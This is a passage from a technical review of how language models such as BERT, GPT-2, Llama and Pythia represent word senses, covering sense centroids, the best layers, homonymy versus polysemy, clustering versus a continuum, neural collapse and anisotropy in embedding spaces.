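Fine-tuning is more accurate overall when data are plentiful, but centroids are better for rare senses and need far fewer examples. "Pitcher" is an extreme case, with 6,403 training sentences about baseball players and 18 about containers. With 1% of these sentences, centroids scored a macro F1 of 100 and fine-tuning scored 49.9, about what a model would get by always choosing the baseball sense. Fine-tuning reduces the total number of errors, which favours common senses, whereas each centroid depends only on the examples of its own sense.

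In a further experiment, three examples per sense worked nearly as well as thirty. This is plausible because, if a sense's vectors scatter around their true mean with variance σ², the expected squared error of a centroid from n independent examples is σ² / n. Using three examples instead of one removes two thirds of that error, and adding 27 more can remove at most the remaining third.

These nouns were easy, however. A classifier that used only static vectors for the words in the sentence was right 93.8% of the time. Verbs are harder. On the standard test collection, the larger BERT scored 75.1 for nouns and 63.2 for verbs. WordNet lists 41 senses for the verb "run", twelve of which describe some kind of motion, and three examples may not be enough to distinguish those.

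Centroids are no longer needed for the best accuracy. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 language models by giving them a word in context and a list of its WordNet senses. The best model chose correctly 95.6% of the time, on a test set in which lexicographers had changed 211 labels and removed 56 unanswerable items. Even so, three lexicographers agreed only moderately on the hard cases. Some of the errors in the older centroid results are therefore probably errors in the labels, like the one for "land bank". Centroids are now useful because they show what a model's vectors contain, which a correct multiple-choice answer can't do.

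### The best layer in a decoder

The broadest comparison of layers is by Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*. They examined 21 models using 100 English words with two unrelated meanings, and had GPT-4o write ten sentences for each meaning. At every layer, they measured the angles between a word's vectors. Leaving aside a correction for the similarity of random words, their score is:

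score = mean angle between different meanings − mean angle within one meaning

If vectors with the same meaning are 45 degrees apart on average and vectors with different meanings are 60 degrees apart, the score is the difference, 15. The same-meaning angle serves as a baseline, which Scott and colleagues' distances lack. The table shows the best layer for six of the models, as a share of the network's depth.

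| Model | Family | Best layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Encoder | 50% | 25.3 |
| BERT-large | Encoder | 63% | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Decoder | 19% | 16.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | Decoder | 100% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Decoder | 29% | 15.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 88% | 13.0 |

The best depth for separating a word's meanings varies among decoders. It was between 19% and 25% of the way through the three Llama 3 models, between 29% and 39% through the three Qwen models, and in the last third of the GPT-2 models. Size made little difference among the newer decoders. Llama's 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models scored almost the same, and the smallest Qwen scored highest in its family. Meanings that differ in part of speech were usually further apart than two meanings of a noun, so some of the separation reflects grammar.

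A probe on Gemma produced different results. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a linear classifier at each layer of two versions of the 12-billion-parameter model to predict the 1,000 most common senses in SemCor. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and partly recovered later, but the later layers were no better than the early ones. The paper attributes this to higher layers increasingly representing the whole sequence rather than single tokens.

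The task may also explain part of the difference. A classifier choosing among 1,000 senses of many words can often succeed by recognising the word and predicting its most common sense. Early layers suit this because their vectors are still close to their starting values. Ma and colleagues compared only occurrences of the same word, so recognising the word could not raise their score. The first 40% of the layers is a sensible place to start when separating the senses of a known word in Llama or Qwen, and a few labelled examples are enough to check the choice.

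Cosine similarity may miss some of the separation between senses. *Perturbation* (2026) compared it with a learning-based method that replaces an ambiguous word in one sentence with a made-up word, "glam", and measures similarity by the effect on other sentences. For 20 ambiguous words, this method separated the senses better than cosine similarity in three of five language models, even though cosine similarity was measured at its best-performing layer.

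Without labelled examples, a decoder's vectors have been less useful. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) replaced the centroids with dictionary definitions. They added a set of sense vectors to SmolLM2, a frozen decoder with 360 million parameters, and trained the added vectors on ordinary text. To classify a word, they compared its pattern of sense activations with the pattern for each definition. This method scored an F1 of 64.95 on the standard collection, slightly below the 65.2 from always choosing the first sense in WordNet. Choosing the definition to which the original model assigned the highest probability scored only 56.2. The added vectors clearly help, but they need extra training, so the result doesn't measure how well the original activations separate senses.

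### What missing context costs

A decoder's vector for "bank" in "The bank was muddy" can't reflect "muddy", which comes later, so any method that reads the word's sense from that vector can only guess from "The bank".

It is still unclear how much seeing the words on the right matters in ordinary text. Ma and colleagues conclude that models with access to both sides represent ambiguous words better, and DeBERTa's lead over a Llama model about 18 times its size supports that conclusion. But RoBERTa-large, which also uses both sides, scored below all the Llama and Qwen models. The models also differ in training data and task, so the scores can't show how much of DeBERTa's lead is due to the words on the right. Direct comparisons are rare even for particular kinds of word. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) found no earlier systematic comparison of encoders and decoders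 on the senses of modal verbs, such as "must".

Two techniques from other research could isolate how much accuracy a decoder loses because it can't see the words after an ambiguous word. One is to compare Weller and colleagues' paired encoders and decoders, which have the same size and training data but different training tasks. A cleaner test would use a single decoder and have it process each sentence twice, as in Sakata and colleagues' study of entities. The gain in accuracy from the ambiguous word's first copy to its second would estimate the loss. Repetition can change the vectors for other reasons, so the test would also need sentences in which every clue comes before the word. If accuracy rose just as much for those, the gain would be due to repetition rather than the extra context.

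## Whether senses are separate clusters or a continuum

The nearest-centroid rule can correctly sort the uses of "bank" by sense whether they form two separate clusters or opposite ends of a single cluster. The arrangement a model produces may depend on the word, because some words have more distinct meanings than others.

### Homonyms, polysemes and doubts about senses

A homonym is a word form with unrelated meanings, and a polyseme is one with related meanings. Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, give the example of "match", a homonym that can mean a stick for lighting fires or a game. "School" is a polyseme that can mean the building, the institution or the staff. Polysemy is much more common than homonymy. It also matters less for understanding, because a reader has to choose the right meaning of "match" but can often follow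 a sentence about a school without deciding between the building and the institution.

Some linguists doubt that the senses of such words are distinct. *I don't believe in word senses* (Kilgarriff, 2008; first published 1997) starts from the linguist Alan Cruse's distinction between context that selects one of several meanings, as with "bank", and context that highlights one aspect of a single meaning. For example, oiling a bike concerns its moving parts and drying it concerns its surfaces, but "bike" has the same meaning in both cases.

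One test for whether a word has separate senses is to put both uses into one sentence. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can mean two fish or two weapons, but not one of each, so "pike" is ambiguous. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" can mean that one raised his left hand and the other his right, so "hand" has one general sense. The test is less helpful for borderline words. If Ellen bought some beans and so did Harry, it is unclear whether Ellen's could be plants and Harry's food, and dictionaries disagree about words like this. Kilgarriff concludes that people group a word's uses to suit a purpose, and that without a purpose there are no senses to find. On that view, a model that spread the uses of "bean" along a continuum would represent the word accurately.

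### The case against clusters

Yenicelik and colleagues tested for regions and gaps separately, using the last layer of BERT and SemCor's sense labels. To test for regions, they took up to 500 occurrences of a word, reduced the vectors to a few principal components and trained a linear classifier to separate the word's two most common senses. They balanced the senses by repeating examples of the rarer one, so guessing would be right about half the time. The first three columns of the table give their results on occurrences outside the training set.

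| Components | Share of variation kept | Accuracy | Implied distance between centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 74% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 44% | 80% | 1.7 |
| 30 | 54% | 82% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 70% | 87% | 2.3 |
| 75 | 79% | 83% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 85% | 89% | 2.5 |

The last column is a rough estimate of what these accuracies imply about gaps. It assumes that the two senses are equally common and that their vectors follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, then determines how often the best flat boundary is right:

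accuracy = Φ(distance / 2)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Under these assumptions, the combined cloud has a dip in the middle only if the centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart, which means an accuracy above 84%. Even at 89%, the density halfway between the centres is about nine tenths of that at the peaks. These accuracies are therefore consistent with a single cloud or two barely distinct peaks.

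The estimate probably exaggerates the overlap, because a classifier trained on a few hundred vectors won't find the best boundary. Accuracy also varies a lot by word. For nouns with clearly different senses, Loureiro and colleagues' centroids gave the right sense about 96% of the time. If the two senses were equally common, that would put their centres about 3.5 standard deviations apart and make the density between them less than half that at the peaks, so such nouns could well have real gaps between their senses.

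Yenicelik and colleagues tested for gaps with five clustering algorithms, none of which found distinct clusters with its default settings. They then tuned the settings over 300 trials to match WordNet's senses as closely as possible. The best algorithm reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.457, and the other four scored between 0.17 and 0.32. The researchers set 0.7 as the minimum for a substantial match and concluded that BERT's senses occupy regions that pass seamlessly into one another.

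The best algorithm was a modified version of Chinese Whispers, which works on a network of vectors. It links two vectors if their cosine similarity is high enough:

cutoff = mean similarity + c × standard deviation of the similarities

For example, with a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 and c = 1, the method links only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.6. Each vector starts with its own label and repeatedly adopts the label with the most support among the vectors linked to it, until densely linked groups share a label. The result depends heavily on c, since a low value joins all the vectors into one group and a high value splits even a smooth cloud of vectors into pieces.

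For the same reason, the failure of the default settings is weak evidence. DBSCAN, another of the five, treats two vectors as neighbours only if they are within a fixed distance of each other. A default distance that suits other data may be far too small or too large for BERT's vectors.

### What the "arms" clusters leave open

A low adjusted Rand index can mean that there are no gaps, or that there are gaps where the dictionary has no boundary. The paper's main example, "arms", suggests the second explanation. Chinese Whispers divided the word's occurrences into four groups, and the paper gives one example sentence for each. In the first, a woman in handcuffs tries to move her arms to the front. In the second, someone sweeps a man into her arms and kisses him. The third is about the robotic arms of a space shuttle, and the fourth is about the arms race. Yenicelik and colleagues read the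 first three groups as the same sense, a person's arms, used with different sentiments: scared, loving and confident.

A hypothetical example shows how much the index penalizes such a result. Suppose 75 of 100 occurrences refer to limbs and 25 to weapons, and the algorithm returns four clusters of 25, three for limbs and one for weapons. No cluster mixes the two senses, yet the index is only 0.33, because most pairs of limb occurrences are split between clusters. A score of 0.457 is therefore compatible with clean gaps between dictionary senses, as long as there are also gaps within them.

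The sentiment explanation is doubtful. The third group may differ in meaning, because it refers to robotic arms and WordNet has a separate sense for things that resemble an arm. The first two sentences differ in topic as well as mood, since one is about an arrest and the other about a romance. Comparing happy and frightened sentences about the same situation would be a better test of sentiment.

The study also covers few words. The classifier results in the table average over only "was", "one" and "is", because SemCor has too few labelled examples of most other words. Two of these are forms of "be", whose senses even people find hard to tell apart, and all three are very different from words like "bank". The clustering experiment used twelve words, six for development and six for testing, among them "run", "bank" and "key". All the vectors came from the last layer of one model. The paper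 also presents a plot of "run" on two principal components as a counterexample to clear distinctions between senses, but such plots can hide gaps between clusters. Yenicelik and colleagues also raise a problem with the labels, asking whether BERT represents meaning more flexibly than WordNet does.

*In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026), a larger study, found the same mismatch with dictionary senses. It sampled words from SemCor without favouring ambiguous ones, so that the data had a realistic mix of common and rare senses. It compared existing systems, clusters of pre-trained embeddings, and language models prompted to sort the uses of each word. None of the unsupervised methods did better than putting all uses of a word into one cluster.

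This is weaker evidence about gaps than it seems, because the B-cubed F1 score they used favours the simple rule when one sense dominates. Suppose nine of a word's ten occurrences have one sense and the tenth has another. Putting all ten in one cluster scores 0.90. A method that correctly isolates the tenth occurrence but also splits the other nine into groups of five and four scores only 0.71. A method that finds a rare sense can therefore score lower than the simple rule if it also finds divisions the dictionary lacks. Results improved when the researchers added information from Wiktionary, an online dictionary, which suggests that the vectors alone don't show how lexicographers would divide a word's senses.

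### Words that divide cleanly and words that don't

Whether senses form separate clusters or a continuum may depend on the word. In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) tested whether BERT's vectors reflect how many senses a word has and how cleanly its uses divide into senses. They chose 418 English words with one WordNet sense and 418 with several, and measured each word's self-similarity over ten SemCor sentences. For the words with several senses, they used three sets of sentences: one with as many different senses as possible, one chosen at random and one in which the word always had the same sense.

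At every layer, one-sense words had the highest self-similarity, followed by words with several senses in same-sense sentences, then in random sentences, then in varied ones. The drop from same-sense to varied sentences is expected if different senses lie further apart. The gap between one-sense words and words in same-sense sentences is more surprising, because every word in that comparison has only one meaning across its ten sentences. Garí Soler and Apidianaki infer that BERT has learned from its training text which words have several senses. Another possible reason is that a sense of a versatile word such as "room" occurs in more varied situations than the only sense of "hotel". Under either explanation, the embeddings for a single sense can be quite spread out.

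Frequency complicates the result, because words with several senses tend to be more common. When the researchers matched the groups for frequency, and separately for part of speech, the differences shrank but the order stayed the same. A classifier that used BERT's similarities to tell one-sense words from the others was right 79% of the time, compared with 77% for one that used only frequency, a difference of two or three of the 126 test words. BERT had a clearer advantage at sorting words into four groups by their number of senses, with 49% accuracy against 41% for frequency and 25% for chance.

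Self-similarity can't distinguish clusters from a continuum, because it is an average over all pairs of a word's occurrences. Suppose ten occurrences form two tight groups of five, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.3 between them. The average is about 0.57, the same as if there were no groups and every pair had a similarity of 0.57.

Their second experiment addresses the question more directly. It used 56 words with ten sentences each, and people had rated how similar in meaning each pair of a word's uses was, from 1 to 5. The uses of "rock" should be easy to divide into stone and music, while those of "book" are harder to divide into the object and its contents. For each word, the researchers clustered BERT's vectors with several numbers of clusters and kept the highest average silhouette. They then compared these scores with how well the raters agreed and how rarely they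 chose the middle of the scale, both signs that a word's uses divide cleanly.

BERT's silhouettes had a rank correlation of 0.69 with agreement between raters, fairly close to the 0.80 for silhouettes computed from the human ratings. For the share of middling ratings, the best correlation was −0.46 with BERT's vectors and −0.48 with the human ratings. Words whose senses people find easy to divide therefore tend to have vectors that divide well. The correlations are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best layer for each measure. They also compare only how words rank, not where clusters begin, so a high rank for "rock" doesn't establish that there is empty space between its stone and music senses. Layer 10 of 12 predicted agreement best and later layers did slightly worse, so Yenicelik and colleagues probably lost only a little separation by using the last layer.

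### Related meanings lie closer together

Haber and Poesio compared homonyms and polysemes. They wrote short sentences for 28 nouns, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and "The newspaper got wet from the rain", and asked people how similar the noun's meaning was in each pair of sentences. In a second task, people rated sentences that combined two uses, as in a newspaper that fired its editor and got wet from the rain. Such combinations sound odd when the meanings are too far apart. The table compares the average ratings with the cosine similarity of vectors from BERT-large, summed over its last four layers.

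| Pair of uses | Similarity rating | Acceptability when combined | BERT-large similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sense of a polyseme | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Related senses | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated meanings | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

BERT's scores cover a narrower range than people's similarity ratings, but in both, related senses such as those of "newspaper" are much closer to identical meanings than to unrelated ones. They are about 22% of the way from identical to unrelated in people's ratings and about 17% of the way in BERT's vectors.

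Across all pairs, BERT-large's similarities had a correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, compared with 0.21 for a baseline that averaged static word2vec vectors. Homonyms raised BERT-large's correlation by adding pairs that are easy to recognise as different. An earlier study by Haber and Poesio, which included few homonyms, found a correlation of only 0.21 for the smaller BERT, though its ratings were also noisier. A stricter comparison, of the pattern of similarities among each polyseme's senses, gave an average correlation of 0.49 between BERT-large and people.

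The researchers also clustered each noun's vectors with Ward's method, and the results depended on the type of polysemy. The clusters were consistently good for words that alternate between an animal and its meat ("lamb", "chicken"), a meal and an event ("lunch", "dinner"), or a process and its result ("construction", "settlement"). They were consistently wrong for "beer", "wine", "milk" and "juice", which can mean either the drink or its container.

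Context may explain the difference. A living chicken pecks and a cooked one has a flavour, so the two uses tend to occur with different words. A glass of beer and the beer inside it are found in the same bars and kitchens, so if a model learns from surrounding words, it has less basis for separating those uses. Problems with the labels may also contribute, since the similarities for drinks followed no consistent pattern from one word to the next. Kilgarriff's doubts apply here too, because a reader rarely needs to decide whether someone ordered the liquid or the glass.

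A single word can have both kinds of structure. The uses of "magazine" as a publication fell into three groups, for the object, the contents and the company, and the last two were closest together. The unrelated sense, a store for ammunition, was clearly separate from all three. A single silhouette score for the whole word would hide this difference, because related senses lower each other's scores while an isolated sense scores high. Marques and colleagues therefore recommend scoring two senses at a time.

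These clusters are still weak evidence of gaps. Each sense had only a few sentences, so a group often consisted of two or three vectors, and Ward's method can cut any set of points into groups. It also produced an average of 3.5 or 4.2 clusters per word, depending on the stopping rule, while the words had an average of 3.0 senses.

### Graded similarity in decoders

Haber and Poesio couldn't test GPT-2 because all their sentences begin with "The" and the noun, which gives a decoder no context to distinguish the uses. The sentences in Trott and Bergen's *RAW-C* (2021) avoid this problem because the word that determines the noun's meaning comes before it, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". People rated how related the two uses were on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings varied more among polysemes than among homonyms, as we would expect if some related senses are closer than others.

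Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used 504 of these sentence pairs to test Pythia, a family of decoders that share the same training data but differ in size. They measured the cosine distance between the two vectors for the noun and calculated how much of the variation in human ratings it explained. At the best layer, it explained 15% for the model with 14 million parameters, 52% for 410 million and 60% for 6.9 billion. The comparable figure for people was 64%. Most of the improvement came between 14 million and 410 million parameters, and the largest model, with 12 billion, did slightly worse than the 6.9-billion one.

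This is good evidence that distances in decoders track human judgements, but not that the distances are graded. A third of the pairs in the full dataset use the same sense twice, so a model that distinguished only "same" from "different" could explain much of the variation. Trott and Bergen had checked for this in BERT and ELMo by first accounting for whether the two uses had the same sense and whether the word was a homonym or a polyseme. The distances still improved the prediction of human judgements. Running the same check on Pythia would show whether this result holds for decoders.

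An average rating near the middle of the scale doesn't prove that individual people see meaning as a continuum. If half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5, the average is 3 although nobody chose it. Garí Soler and Apidianaki used the share of middling ratings, which avoids this problem because it counts each person's judgements separately.

Decoders don't always place related meanings much closer together than unrelated ones. Scott and colleagues also tested words whose meanings have drifted apart, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. In GPT-2's middle layers, the average distance between meanings was 0.19 for these words and 0.22 for homonyms, and the distances changed in the same way across layers for both kinds. The small difference may reflect the choice of words. "Mouse" is a polyseme by origin, but its two meanings now have about as little in common as those of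 many homonyms, and much less than the animal and meat meanings of "lamb".

Scott and colleagues' results also show why a continuum in the last layers needn't mean that the model distinguishes the senses less clearly. The vectors for two uses of a word moved closer together in late layers, while the model's next-word predictions grew further apart. They think this could explain a 2024 finding by Capone and colleagues, who prompted decoder models to rate the similarity of word uses. The models' ratings matched human ratings moderately well but were only weakly related to the similarity of the models' own vectors.

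Artificial words avoid the dispute over dictionary senses, because the researcher knows which meanings they combine. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes and children's stories after replacing some words with blends. "Structalade" stood for both "structure" and "marmalade", like a homonym, while "papango" stood for both "mango" and "papaya", like a general term for the two fruits. For this test, the blends replaced half the occurrences of the original words, so the models also learned the originals.

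The researchers then compared a neutral sentence, "This is another structalade, like the other one", with a version that ended in one of the original words. They measured whether the added word moved the vector at the end of the sentence towards the vector for a sentence about only marmalade or only structure. It did for the artificial homonyms, mainly in the middle layers, but the vectors hardly moved for the general terms.

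The models may resolve an ambiguity but leave a general term general, much as a reader can leave "hand" unspecified. Regneri and colleagues acknowledge that the result could also arise because mango and papaya had similar vectors from the start. If a "papango" sentence already has a similarity of 0.95 to a mango sentence, the added word can raise it by at most 0.05. The measurement also comes from the end of the sentence rather than from the blend, so it doesn't show whether the blend's occurrences form clusters.

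The experiment covers only the two extremes, using the least similar pairs of words for the homonyms and highly similar pairs for the general terms. Blending pairs at every level of similarity in between and measuring the resulting vectors would test the continuum directly. If a gap appeared only beyond a certain difference in meaning, models would separate general words from ambiguous ones roughly as linguists do. If the separation grew smoothly with the difference in meaning, researchers would have to choose where to draw the line.

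## Why clusters form and how they affect isotropy

Language models learn to predict tokens without being given labels for nouns, places or the senses of "bank". Clusters that match these categories must therefore come from the prediction task itself, the network's design or the statistics of the text. The prediction task is the easiest of these to analyse, because a simple formula links the last layer's vectors to the model's predictions.

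### From predictions to positions

A decoder's output layer turns the final vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Let h be the vector that enters this layer and E_v the output vector that the model has learned for token v. The probability of v as the next token is:

p(v) = exp(E_v · h) / Σᵤ exp(E_u · h)

Suppose the model predicts exactly the same probabilities in two contexts, with final vectors h and h′. The scores E_v · h and E_v · h′ must then differ by the same constant for every token. Subtracting the equation for one token, u, from the equation for another, v, removes this constant:

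(E_v − E_u) · (h − h′) = 0

The two final vectors can therefore differ only in directions that raise or lower every token's score equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, if three tokens have output vectors (1, 0, 5), (0, 1, 5) and (0, 0, 5), the final vector (2, 1, 0) gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0, while (2, 1, 7) gives them 37, 36 and 35. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in both cases. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of output vectors in a space of far fewer dimensions, so there are usually few or no such directions. Identical predictions then require nearly identical vectors.

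The argument is weaker when predictions are only similar. If a model gives "of" a probability above 99.9% in two contexts, the scores of all other tokens hardly matter, and the two vectors can still be far apart.

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves that if a model predicts accurately, tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar output vectors. The proof measures the difference between two tokens' contexts on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The possible error on that scale is √(ε / p), where ε is the model's prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer token. With ε = 0.0001, the possible error is 0.1 if the rarer token makes up 1% of the text. If it makes up 0.01%, the possible error is 1, the whole scale, so the result no longer constrains the vectors. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the distances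 between groups had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts.

Part-of-speech regions may form because words of the same type, such as nouns, occur in similar contexts and so should get similar output vectors. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same table for output vectors and starting vectors, so their nouns would be close together even before the first layer.

How contextual embeddings cluster depends on what the model is trained to predict. A decoder uses its final vector at "river" to predict the next word, so that vector should lie near the one for "lake" in a sentence that could continue the same way. An encoder predicts hidden words from the context on both sides, so its final vectors should depend more on which words fit the position, which is a more direct reason for them to cluster by grammar and meaning.

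### Neural collapse

Predicting the next token is a form of classification, with one class for each token. In image classifiers, long training can lead to an extreme form of clustering called neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, describe its four properties. All final vectors in a class converge to their centroid. The centroids become equally far from the overall average and from each other. The output vectors line up with the centroids. Finally, the output layer chooses the class whose centroid is nearest to the final vector.

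With three classes, the centroids point 120 degrees apart, and with four they form a regular tetrahedron. In general, for C classes, the cosine similarity between any two centred centroids is:

cos = −1 / (C − 1)

This arrangement contains no information about how the classes are related. In a fully collapsed image classifier, pictures of cars are as far from pictures of trucks as from pictures of dogs.

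Neural collapse normally requires equally common classes, at most one more class than there are dimensions, unambiguous labels, and training that continues after the model has stopped making errors. Language modelling meets none of these conditions. Wu and Papyan used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It contains 29,233 different tokens, each of which is a class, but their widest models had only 1,024 dimensions. Over half the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only about three quarters of these, so even a perfect model can't always predict the next token correctly.

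One study trained decoders with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters and found that larger models, and those trained for longer, moved part of the way towards collapse. Vectors with the same next token formed tighter clusters relative to the distances between the clusters' centroids, and the centroids spread more evenly in all directions. But the output vectors did not line up with the centroids.

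The measure of compactness has a flaw, however. For two classes with variances σ₁² and σ₂² and centroids μ₁ and μ₂, it is:

variability = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2 ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖⁴)

Doubling the length of every vector multiplies the numerator by 4 and the denominator by 16, so the measure falls to a quarter of its value even though the arrangement is unchanged. Wu and Papyan also report that centroids lie further from the overall average in wider and longer-trained models, which may account for part of the decline. Agreement between the output layer and the nearest-centroid rule also rose with scale and does not depend on vector length, so it is better evidence of movement towards collapse.

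To separate the effect of collapse from that of model size, they trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Agreement with the nearest-centroid rule explained 49% of the variation in how well these models predicted new text, and compactness explained 19%. This doesn't show that collapse improves prediction, since a favourable data order could cause both.

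### Semantic groups that appear and fade

Neural collapse is hard to reconcile with one explanation of how language models learn meaning. In this explanation, contexts that can continue with the same words get similar vectors, as would "San Francisco is famous for its" and other contexts that allow "beaches" or "restaurants". But long contexts hardly ever occur twice, so nearly every one appears in training with only one next token. Under the ideal conditions for collapse, a context's final vector would then depend only on that token and would not reflect any similarity in meaning to contexts with different next tokens.

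*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies this puzzle with transformers trained on artificial languages. The simplest language has 800 examples, each made of a unique number, a shade of colour and a variety of shape. The model has to predict one of eight labels, such as "red_circle" for "768 dark_red small_circle". The labels are separate tokens, so nothing in the training objective makes "red_circle" more closely related to "red_square" than to "blue_star".

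The models nevertheless grouped examples by colour and shape early in training. At each stage, the researchers computed the similarity of every pair of final vectors and correlated it with the number of attributes the pair shared. For some models the correlation came close to 1. After 10,000 passes through the data, this structure weakened and the vectors moved towards the equal spacing of neural collapse. The largest models showed both phases most clearly, so the early grouping wasn't caused by a lack of room. The grouping also appeared when the researchers left out pairs with the same label, so it didn't merely reflect how tightly each label's examples cluster.

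The second language had subjects, verbs and objects, and the third had nested phrases. Both showed the same rise and fall, but in the third the semantic groups peaked later and remained faintly visible at the end, especially in narrow models.

The early phase probably occurs because related inputs receive similar training updates. "Dark_red" and "light_red" occur with the same set of labels, so each update tends to move their vectors in similar directions. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in a much simpler model that adds up its input vectors and scales the sum to length 1, so the effect does not require attention or multiple layers. They also proved that this model's first training step favours the semantic arrangement, under certain assumptions about the starting values. Without the scaling, the simple model kept its semantic groups to the end of training.

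It is unclear how far these results apply to real language models. The artificial languages have a few hundred or a few thousand examples, which the models saw thousands of times, whereas a language model sees most of its text once or a few times. Real models may never leave the early phase, which would explain why researchers find semantic regions in them. Short contexts also recur in real text with different continuations, and nobody knows how much they contribute.

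### A possible reason for looser word groups

The same study found that grouping by label was generally strongest near the output, while semantic groups could remain visible in earlier layers. This suggests how next-word prediction could loosen word groups in a decoder's last layers. In "the bank of the river" and "the bank account", the model has to predict "of" from one final vector at "bank" and "account" from the other, so training pushes the two vectors apart. It also pulls together the vectors at different words that precede "of". In earlier layers, the vectors at "bank" can still retain much of the starting vector they share.

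No experiment has tested this explanation directly. A test could find each vector's nearest neighbours at every layer and count how many share its word and how many share its most likely next token. If prediction is the cause, the share with the same next token should rise as the share with the same word falls. Neural collapse would also require contexts that precede "river" to lie as far from those that precede "stream" as from those that precede "Tuesday". If the "river" and "stream" contexts remain closer to each other, ordinary prediction is a sufficient explanation.

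Evidence from BERT suggests that next-token prediction is not the only cause. Ethayarajh found that occurrences of a word also become less alike towards the upper layers of BERT, which predicts hidden words rather than the next one. However, BERT's training mostly scores predictions at hidden positions, so it puts less direct pressure on the final vectors of visible words. Applying the same neighbour test to encoders and decoders with matched training data would show how much the training task matters.

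### The narrow cone

Clusters are one way vectors can be unevenly distributed, and anisotropy, the lack of isotropy, is another. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) defines a set of vectors as isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, which means its covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix. A ball of points is isotropic, and a line of points in a space with several dimensions is as anisotropic as possible. Because variance is measured around the average, moving the whole set does not change its isotropy.

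The best-known finding about isotropy in language models is based on a different measure, the average cosine similarity between random words, which Ethayarajh used as a baseline. This average should be 0 if vectors point equally in all directions, but it was above 0 in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 except ELMo's input layer, and was generally higher in upper layers. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone and that this is inherent to adding context, or at least a by-product of it.

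Averages are also high in current models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports averages between 0.86 and 0.99 in the layers where each multilingual model's representations of different languages overlap most. Anisotropy also depends on the model's design. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) notes that the Pythia decoders are less anisotropic than other transformers but still much more anisotropic than state-space models, which summarise earlier text in a running state instead of using attention.

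A high average cosine does not prove that the vectors vary more in some directions than in others. Let m be the length of the average vector and s² the total variance around it. If the variance is spread over many dimensions, the average cosine is approximately:

average cosine ≈ m² / (m² + s²)

When the vectors' shared offset is three times their spread (m = 3, s = 1), the formula gives an average cosine of 0.9, even if the vectors form a perfectly round ball around their average. Subtracting the average vector from each one lowers the average cosine to 0 without changing the ball's shape. An average cosine of 0.99 would require a shared offset about ten times the spread. Rudman and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a shared offset makes isotropic data look anisotropic by this measure.

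Part of the offset may come from the way models learn their output vectors. In a training step of size η, the output vector of every token v other than the correct one changes by:

change in E_v = −η p(v) h

All these vectors move in the same direction, away from h, though by different amounts. Only the correct token's vector moves towards h. *Too Much in Common* (2021) argues that these steps add up to a shared drift, which gives the vectors common components rather than confining them to a narrow cone. The drift primarily affects the vocabulary's output vectors, but in a model that uses the same table for input and output, it also affects the starting vectors.

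Other researchers attribute anisotropy to rare words or to attention itself. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) add evidence from training. They found that updates are concentrated in a few directions, which they could identify from the model's activations. In decoders, frequent tokens' vectors also moved less than rare ones' after the early phase of training, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and movement. In two encoders, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1.

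Early studies treated anisotropy as a defect, but Bernas and colleagues cite several results that cast doubt on this view. The multilingual comparison adds to that doubt, because the two model families that transferred best between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also among the most anisotropic. It concludes that anisotropy harms certain measurements of what languages share, but not transfer itself.

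### Isotropy inside clusters

An embedding space can look anisotropic as a whole but isotropic within each cluster. If the vectors form two separate balls, variance is high along the line between them, but within each ball it is the same in every direction. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) identified isolated clusters in language models' embedding spaces and argued that isotropy exists in the space when the analysis accounts for them.

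Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, tested the idea on GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. They used k-means to divide the vectors into clusters and subtracted each cluster's centroid from its members. They then measured isotropy with a score based on a partition function. For a direction u of length 1, the function is a sum over all vectors wᵢ, and the score compares its lowest and highest values:

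F(u) = Σᵢ exp(u · wᵢ)

score = min F(u) / max F(u)

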